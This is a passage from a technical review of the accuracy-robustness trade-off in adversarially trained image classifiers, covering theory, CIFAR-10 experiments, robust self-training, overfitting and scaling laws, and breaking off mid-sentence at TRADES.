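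The bound requires a budget of at least $2\eta$, here 0.06. With a budget of 0.01, the average of the weak features would still have a mean of $0.02y$ after the attack, and a classifier that used it would have 97.7% robust accuracy. A budget of 0.03 would reduce that accuracy to 50%. An attacker with a budget of 1 or more could cancel the strong feature too, making 95% robust accuracy impossible. The conflict also depends on the strong feature being wrong sometimes, because if $\tau$ were 1, the weak features could not improve accuracy.

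Tsipras and colleagues then analysed how training in this setting affects a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. They assumed access to the whole distribution, $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $\tau \le 0.975$. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero and gives an accuracy of $\tau$ on both measures, because an attacker can lower the correct class's advantage by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, where $w_i$ are the weights. Weighting a feature therefore helps only if its average agreement with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, exceeds $\varepsilon$.

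They looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates fives from sevens in MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.2. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. It also removed the weight from pixels that correlated only weakly with the label. For the adversarially trained classifier, the paper gives test accuracies of 70.05% clean and 74.65% robust, which cannot both be correct because robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy.

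### Non-robust features in photographs

An artificial problem shows only that a forced choice is possible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same ingredients in photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. In a two-class problem, $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and it is a robust feature if the agreement survives the worst allowed perturbation:

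$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] > 0 \ \text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0 \ \text{(robust)}.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its agreement with the label. In the artificial problem above, an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower the strong feature's agreement only from 0.90 to 0.84, so that feature is robust. The same attacker can lower each weak feature's agreement from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features are non-robust.

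Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image, they then took a second training image at random and altered its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until it produced nearly the same values as the first in the network's last hidden layer. The altered picture received the first image's label. It contains the features that the robust network uses to recognise the first image, while its other features come from an unrelated picture and should have no connection with the label. Ilyas and colleagues built a control dataset in the same way from a network with standard training. They trained new networks on both datasets by standard training and tested them on the original test images:

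| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network's features | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network's features | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

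The networks in the first and third rows were trained the same way, yet one kept 4.49% accuracy under the smaller attack and the other kept 48.20%. Much of the fragility of ordinary networks therefore comes from the content of their training images. The separation was imperfect, since training on the rebuilt images gave far less robustness to attacks of size 0.5 than adversarial training did.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify photographs. For each training image, they chose a new class and used PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to alter the image so that a standard network would assign it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "frog" or "truck". When the new classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on these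 images still classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

A harsher version labeled each image as the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned patterns that people do not see and that hold on new images. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, the scores were 87.9% for the first version and 64.4% for the harsher one. These scores are less striking because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so always answering "dog" would score about 58%.

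Ilyas and colleagues mention two qualifications from other researchers. Gabriel Goh found that the robust features of the randomly relabelled images still carry a little information, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can learn nothing that helps it classify new images, so non-robust features are not the only source of fragility.

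Adversarial training can be expected to reduce clean accuracy if it stops a network from using predictive patterns. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still cite this account and the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as explanations of the trade-off. But useful non-robust features do not by themselves make the loss unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. The loss is unavoidable only if the robust features leave errors that only non-robust features could correct, as in the artificial problem, where the strong feature is misleading in 5% of examples. The CIFAR-10 experiments do not measure how many such errors remain. Adversarial training reached 90.83% clean accuracy, but this is the result of one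 training method, not an upper limit for robust classifiers.

### Trade-offs between Gaussian classes

The best classifier for classes with a Gaussian (normal) distribution can be calculated, which shows what the trade-off depends on. Accuracy and robustness can conflict when the shape of the data does not match the norm that limits the attacker. Suppose two equally common classes have two features, one with mean $1.5y$ and standard deviation 1, the other with mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 0.1. The best clean classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1.5 and 20, and its accuracy is 99.4%. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduces this to 6.5%, mostly by moving the heavily weighted second feature. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 93.3% clean and 84.1% robust accuracy.

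Ilyas and colleagues analysed Gaussian classes of this kind with any number of features and found that adversarial training learns the true class means but overestimates the spread around them. The classifier therefore treats a narrow feature like the second one as noisier than it is and gives it less weight. As the budget grows, the learned spread becomes more nearly equal in all directions.

Unequal class sizes can create a conflict even in a single dimension. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the best robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes of any relative size, and found that the trade-off grows as the classes become more unequal. A small case shows why. Let each example be one number with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1.5 for a rare class that makes up 10% of the examples and on −1.5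 for the common class. The classifier chooses a threshold and assigns everything above it to the rare class. An attacker who can shift each number by ε in effect moves both centres towards the threshold by ε. The best thresholds are therefore

$$t_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\ln 9}{2 \times 1.5} \approx 0.73, \qquad t_{\text{robust}} = \frac{\ln 9}{2\,(1.5-\varepsilon)},$$

where 9 is the ratio of the class sizes. For ε = 1 the robust threshold is 2.20, and the two classifiers compare as follows:

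| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 | Clean accuracy on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 96.6% | 84.3% | 77.9% |
| 2.20 | 92.4% | 90.1% | 24.3% |

The attack makes the classes harder to distinguish, so the best robust classifier predicts the common class more often, since most examples belong to it. This raises overall robust accuracy by 5.8 points, but the classifier misses three quarters of the rare class even without an attack. If the two classes were equally common, both thresholds would be zero, and the same classifier would have both the best clean accuracy (93.3%) and the best robust accuracy (69.1%).

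All these calculations concern the best possible classifier. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) instead studies the accuracies that adversarial training produces. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) covers models that predict a number rather than a class.

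### The distance between classes in real datasets

Gaussian classes overlap because each can produce any value. If the classes in an image dataset do not overlap and lie far enough apart, an attacker cannot make an image of one class look like another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm.

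| Dataset | Budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds twice the budget, even at the larger budgets in common use, 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first set aside a few bad examples. They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, including one picture that appeared twice, labeled once as a one and once as a five. Restricted ImageNet contained three pictures labeled both as cats and as dogs, and two very noisy images.

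Suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, where $r$ is the perturbation budget, and that a classifier assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest example. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an image within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label does not change. Yang and colleagues proved that such a classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy and that its scores change by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. The margin on CIFAR-10 is wide, since a training image perturbed by 8/255 is still at least 46/255 from every training image of another class.

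Yang and colleagues also showed that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier. They trained standard architectures on data that included the test images, which is acceptable here because the aim was to show that such a classifier exists, not to measure performance on unseen images. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% under attack, on SVHN 100.00% and 99.90%, and on MNIST 99.99% and 99.98%. High accuracy on both measures is therefore possible on these test images. They also cite two papers that estimated the smallest robust error any classifier could have on standard datasets. Both estimates were zero at typical perturbation budgets.

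They conclude from this that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, but the measurements support a narrower claim. The construction requires knowing which class each region of image space belongs to, which is what a classifier has to work out for a new image. Separation guarantees only that images of different classes are more than a certain distance apart, so a photograph of a cat may be far from every training image of a dog and still have one as its nearest neighbour.

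The smallest distance in a sample is also weak evidence about images outside it. Because the ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest difference, two CIFAR-10 images can be 0.212 apart even if 3,071 of their 3,072 entries agree. A sample from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, every pair from opposite classes almost certainly differs by more than 3 on at least one feature, while twice the budget is only 0.12. A classifier that had memorised the sample could therefore label all of it correctly under every allowed perturbation, but any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on fresh examples would still have at most 19% robust accuracy on them.

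Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions, while they measured only finite datasets. They argue that very close pairs, if they exist, must be too rare to appear in the test sets. They also point out that the bound of Tsipras and colleagues requires a budget of at least $2\eta$, whereas real budgets are small compared with the distances they measured. But $2\eta$ is the gap between the class averages on one weak feature, and the measured distances are gaps between individual images. An image dataset could have wide gaps between individual images and tiny gaps between averages, as the artificial problem does.

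Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well to new images. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that even if a perfect classifier exists for some benchmark, current networks may owe part of their clean accuracy to non-robust features and would lose that part when trained robustly.

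### How far the best robust boundary moves

A more recent theorem approaches the question from another side. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two ideal classifiers for a problem with two classes. The Bayes classifier gives every point its more probable label and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. The ideal adversarial classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy at a budget ε. Both are free to draw the decision boundary anywhere. The theorem limits how far apart the two classifiers' decision regions can be:

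$$\text{distance between the regions} \le \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners,} \\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth.} \end{cases}$$

The distance is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region, measured within a bounded part of the space. The constants $C_0$ and $C_1$ depend on the data but not on ε. The theorem also assumes that the data have continuous densities and that one class becomes clearly more probable than the other away from the boundary.

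Morris and colleagues call this distance geometric accuracy, but it differs from test accuracy, as the one-dimensional example with a rare class shows. At ε = 0.1, the best threshold moves by 0.05 and clean accuracy falls by about 0.01 percentage points. At ε = 1, the threshold moves by 1.46 and clean accuracy falls by 4.2 points. Moving the threshold changes accuracy only if examples lie between its old and new positions, and if many do, even a short move could lower accuracy substantially. A bound on the distance therefore bounds the lost accuracy only when combined with knowledge of how many examples lie near the boundary and how evenly the two classes mix there.

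The bound of Tsipras and colleagues, with its factor of 19, applies to every classifier. Morris and colleagues wrongly describe it as a result about linear classifiers, and contrast it with their own theorem, which allows classifiers of any complexity. The two theorems are compatible because the strong feature in the artificial problem takes only two values and so has no continuous density.

For images, the size of the constants matters more than the power of ε. An earlier bound by two of the three authors was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the input. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that expression is 0.999, so shrinking the budget hardly tightens the bound. The new powers do not depend on $d$, but in the smooth case $C_1$ is proportional to $d$, so for CIFAR-10 it is 3,072 times an unknown constant.

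A second theorem extends the result to classifiers fitted to a finite sample, provided the sample has on the order of $\varepsilon^{-kd}$ examples, with $k$ between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, even the smallest exponent gives more than $10^{6900}$ examples. This number is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a training set of 50,000.

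## Why limited data and model size cost accuracy

Even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, training may fail to find it because the training set has too few images or the network is too small to represent it. If these limits cause the loss of clean accuracy, more images or a larger network should reduce it. Researchers have tried both, and their results are the best available evidence on how much of the loss is avoidable.

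### Robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Their problem has two equally common classes, $y=\pm 1$, with $d$ Gaussian features:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}.$$

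The vector $\theta^*$ contains the average of each feature for class +1, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each feature. A learner can estimate $\theta^*$ by multiplying each of $n$ training examples by its label and averaging the results, then use these averages as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose that there are 10,000 features, that every entry of $\theta^*$ is 1 and that $\sigma = 6$. A classifier with the true weights is right on practically every example, even against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. The learned weights give approximately these accuracies:

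| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | above 99.9% | 20% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 86% |
| 20 | above 99.9% | 99.9% |

After training on one example, each weight equals 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 6. On clean data, the noise in the 10,000 weights mostly cancels, and the correct class leads by about 10,000 on average. But an attacker can shift every feature by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the lead by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. The noise doesn't cancel in this sum because every term is nonnegative. It raises the average size of a weight from 1 to about 4.9, so an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can lower the lead by about 24,000. Averaging over 20 examples reduces the average size to about 1.35, and the attacker can then lower the lead by only about 6,800.

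In general, when $\sigma$ is a small enough multiple of $d^{1/4}$, one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For budgets $\varepsilon$ up to a quarter, a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough for 99% robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, up to a constant factor, expected robust accuracy cannot rise noticeably above 50%. In the proof, given the training data, a new example of class +1 comes from a Gaussian cloud around some point $\bar{z}$, and one of class −1 from an identical cloud around $-\bar{z}$. When there are few training examples, every entry of $\bar{z}$ is small enough for the attacker to shift both clouds to the origin, where they coincide.

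How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example again suffices for both kinds of accuracy. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

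The shortage of data is clear on CIFAR-10, where a wide ResNet learned to classify essentially all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of test images. Its clean accuracy was about 87%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. These results explain why robustness is hard to learn, but they don't explain a loss of clean accuracy, since the learner in the Gaussian problem loses none.

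### Correct examples that raise the clean error

Adversarial training trains the network on perturbed images with correct labels. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) used a small regression problem to show that even correctly labelled examples can increase error when data are scarce.

Suppose a learner must predict a number that is exactly a weighted sum of three features, with true weights (1, 0, 1). The learner has fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and it chooses the set with the smallest Euclidean length. The attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to any input, which never changes the true answer.

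1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. The shortest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1), so the learner has only the first weight wrong.
2. The attacker's change turns this example into (1, 1, 0), and the answer is still 1. Adding it to the training data tells the learner that the first two weights sum to 1. The shortest solution splits the sum equally and gives (0.5, 0.5, 1).
3. The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5.

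Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies. If the features are uncorrelated and the first two have mean squares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the expected squared error on clean inputs changes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$, it rises from 1 to 2.75. For other true weights $\theta_1^*$ and $\theta_2^*$ with a positive sum, the extra example raises the clean error exactly when

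$$\lambda_2(\theta_1^* - 3\theta_2^*) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1^* - \theta_2^*).$$

Raghunathan and colleagues also derived the change for any number of features and examples. Let $v$ be the part of the true weights that the extra data reveal, $w$ the part that remains unknown, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of average products of the features. Then

$$\text{clean error before} - \text{clean error after} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v.$$

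In the example, $v = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $w = (0.5, -0.5, 0)$, so the two terms are 2.75 and −4.5. The learner originally had both parts wrong, but the two mistakes cancelled in the second feature, so correcting one left the other with nothing to offset it. The harm disappears if all features vary equally and independently, or if the training data contain enough examples to determine every weight.

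The same mechanism appears in a curve-fitting example where the true function is a staircase. A straight line through a few training points follows the staircase closely. Adding perturbed copies of those points forces the curve to be flat around each one, and a smooth curve that does this deviates far from the staircase elsewhere.

Neural networks are much more complicated than either example, but they fit this explanation in one respect. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as they used more labelled images. They suggest that the loss would vanish with unlimited data. But CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a loss that shrinks over that range may never reach zero.

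### Robust self-training

If the problem is that robust training drags the classifier away from good predictions on clean inputs, unlabelled data can help to hold it in place. Carmon and colleagues, among others, had proposed such a method in 2019, called robust self-training:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled images.
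3. Train a new classifier on both sets of images, with a loss that rewards correct labels on clean images and on perturbed ones.

In the regression example, unlabelled inputs show that the second feature varies much more than the first. The first two weights must still sum to 1, but the learner now chooses them to keep its predictions on unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the original learner's. This gives weights of about (0.91, 0.09, 1) and a clean error of 0.09, compared with 1 before the perturbed example was added and 2.75 after. The attacker's change no longer affects the prediction, so the robust error is also 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard learner, and its robust error equals its clean error.

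They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. The table gives their results for a wide ResNet at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack. TRADES is a form of adversarial training whose loss has separate terms for clean accuracy and robustness.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
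|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points for adversarial training, and by 5.7 and 7.7 points for TRADES. The guessed labels matter for the clean gain. A method that used the same images without labels, training the model only to keep its predictions on them constant under perturbation, had 83.2% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy.

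Some of the loss remains. The best clean accuracy of a robust network in the table is 3.4 points below that of standard training and 4.6 points below that of standard training with the same unlabelled images, so the theorem does not fully hold for networks at this budget. At small budgets, the method gave higher clean accuracy than standard training at every size of labelled training set. The type of perturbation also matters. When the attacker could rotate and shift the image instead of altering pixel values, robust training did not reduce clean accuracy (95.0%, compared with 94.6% for standard training), and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

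### Robust accuracy that falls late in training

Networks with standard training usually keep improving or hold steady on test images, even after they fit the training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images jumped when they first reduced the size of the weight updates, about halfway through training. It then fell steadily while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They call this robust overfitting.

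The table compares the checkpoint that had the highest robust accuracy on the test images to the average over the last five passes through the data. All budgets are in ℓ∞, and the attack is PGD.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
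| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The simple remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on images outside the training set. On CIFAR-10 this raises robust accuracy by 8.2 points but lowers clean accuracy by 0.5, and the pattern is similar on SVHN and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet both accuracies fell late in training, so stopping early improves both. The ImageNet figures are less reliable because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, and its clean accuracy varied by about 14 points over the last five passes.

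Robust overfitting shows up only on new images, under the same attack used in training. This is what one would expect if the training set is too small for robust learning. Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, can be detected on the training images by using a stronger attack.

Early stopping does not need the test images. When training a smaller network, a ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop. This gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. They also tried penalizing large weights, masking a patch of each training image (cutout), and blending pairs of training images (mixup). Without early stopping, none of these did better than early stopping alone.

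Early stopping also changes how much credit newer methods deserve. With the network and attack that Zhang and colleagues had used for TRADES, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% they had reported for TRADES. The 45.8% listed for adversarial training in the robust self-training table therefore understates what labelled data alone can achieve. Compared with the early-stopped network, which had 86.1% clean and 56.8% robust accuracy, robust self-training looks more useful for clean accuracy than for robustness. Rice and colleagues still found a substantial robust gain when they tested extra data directly. On ResNet-18, using the best checkpoint in each case, 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%.

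### Larger networks

A network that fits its training data can still be fragile if its output changes steeply between examples. The Lipschitz constant measures the steepness as the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that keeping it low takes a much larger network than fitting the data does. For $n$ examples with $d$ entries each, and a network with $P$ parameters that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise allows, the bound is

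$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}},$$

where $c$ is a constant, up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the data takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $nd$ is about 154 million. With 50,000 parameters, the square root is 55, and it falls to 1 at 154 million. The unknown constant means that these numbers indicate a scale, not a threshold.

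The result assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussian data and some other distributions. It means, roughly, that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all examples. Photographs may not have this property. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound for arbitrary distributions, with $\sqrt{n/P}$ in place of $\sqrt{nd/P}$, so a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough, though the bound does not prove that such a network exists. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work by Das and colleagues that extends the law from squared error to common classification losses.

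These theorems are about smoothness, but they suggest how a small network could lose clean accuracy. A network with too few parameters must either be steep somewhere or fit some of its training data poorly. Adversarial training penalises steepness, so a small network may fit the data less well. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ordinary ResNet of Tsipras and colleagues lost 12.63 points of clean accuracy and the wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues lost only 7.9, which is consistent with this explanation. The two groups trained their networks separately, so differences in procedure may account for part of the gap.

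Rice and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training wide ResNets of the same depth but different widths. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy at their best checkpoints. But at every width, robust accuracy fell late in training, so a larger network does not prevent robust overfitting.

### Generated images and scaling laws

Real unlabelled images that resemble a given dataset are hard to find in large numbers, but diffusion models can generate substitutes. These networks turn random noise into an image in many small denoising steps, and after training on CIFAR-10 they can produce any number of new images. Researchers usually measure the quality of these images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match.

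Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used such images to measure how robustness grows with data and network size. They trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the test loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of images $D$. For perfect images it is

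$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48.$$

The loss in the fit is the TRADES loss, which is computed from both clean and attacked images. The constant 0.48 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and it rises as image quality falls. According to the fit, network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate. The earlier record holder, a network by Wang, Pang and colleagues with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the number of images it was trained on.

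Bartoldson and colleagues checked this advice by training new networks with TRADES. The networks in the first two rows of the table below were also trained with TRADES, so the rows show roughly what more data and larger networks have achieved on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, labelled images only (Raghunathan and colleagues) | 84.0% | 55.4% | PGD, 20 steps |
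| Same, with 500,000 unlabelled images (Raghunathan and colleagues) | 89.7% | 63.1% | PGD, 20 steps |
| 79 million parameters, mostly generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.11% | 71.59% | AutoAttack |
| Generated images only (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.27% | 71.7% | AutoAttack |
| 366 million parameters, 500 million samples, mostly generated (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

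Clean and robust accuracy both rose at each major step, even though AutoAttack is the harder test. Clean accuracy rose by more than 9 points in total, recovering most of what the first network had lost relative to the 95.2% reached by standard training. However, only the robust networks in this comparison had extra data. The gains are now slowing, especially for clean accuracy. Between the network with 79 million parameters and the one with 366 million, clean accuracy rose by 0.57 points and robust accuracy by 2.12.

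For the largest network, trained on images as good as the best generator's, the scaling law predicts a loss of about 0.70 and a robust accuracy of 73.6%, close to the measured value. Limited network size contributes only 0.06 of that loss, and the limited number of images 0.08. The remaining 0.56 would persist however large the network and dataset became, which would limit robust accuracy to about 84%. With perfect images, the limit would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching 90% would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while their largest training run used a little over $10^{21}$.

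### Images that no longer match their labels

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, that this kind of network cannot do better, or that part of the test is impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated the last possibility. Their best network misclassified 2,629 test images, either without an attack or after AutoAttack had altered them. They showed the attacked versions of these images to three members of their research group and to GPT-4. The three people then classified the clean versions too, and were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked ones. If people would classify all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

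They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because at most one of the four viewers had named the labelled class, and none had done so with high confidence. Some of these images had become unclear, and 39% seemed to show a different class, such as a dog instead of a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

This casts doubt on the assumption that a budget of 8/255 leaves the true label unchanged. It also weakens an argument by Raghunathan and colleagues, who took human vision as proof that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. The wide distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured do not establish that the label stays the same, because a perturbed horse can look like a dog while remaining far from every dog image in the training set.

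The study was small, and the close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The attack targeted the network rather than the viewers, so the 90.46% does not measure human robustness. The predicted ceiling also depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that leaves a loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling nearer 87%.

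Invalid images could also affect clean accuracy if they occur during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the weaker attack used in training. A network trained to label such images as horses may learn to label some real dogs as horses. No experiment has yet measured how much this lowers clean accuracy, but removing invalid images from training would test it directly.

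### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent catalogues show little change in clean accuracy among the most robust networks. Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench, whose CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 run to 2024, lists a network by Amini and colleagues as the most robust, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It has the same architecture as the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues and practically the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is about 1.6 points higher.

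Other recent work aims to make better use of networks already trained on a large dataset. Wang and colleagues took image transformers that had undergone standard training on ImageNet and trained them adversarially on CIFAR-10. In one of them, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting those parameters to zero after training reduced robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.48%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these parameters matter for more than robustness.

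Wang and colleagues then updated only the most important 5% or so of the parameters and froze the rest. Robust accuracy was close to that of updating every parameter, and sometimes higher. On the same network, the method beat low-rank adaptation by 3.04 points of clean accuracy and 2.83 points under PGD. Low-rank adaptation is a common way to adapt a large network by training a few small added matrices. The results suggest that adversarial training may change many weights unnecessarily, and that leaving them alone preserves some of what standard training had learned. They do not show that a small network would be enough, because the frozen parameters still contribute to every prediction.

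## How the training objective sets the balance

More training images and larger networks can raise clean and robust accuracy together. With the data and the network fixed, a researcher can still change the loss that training minimises, but many such changes raise one accuracy and lower the other. They move the network along a trade-off curve, the set of accuracy pairs that a method produces as one of its settings varies. A better objective would raise one accuracy without lowering the other.

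### TRADES and its weight β

Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error, and Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to have one loss term for each. In its usual form, the method minimises

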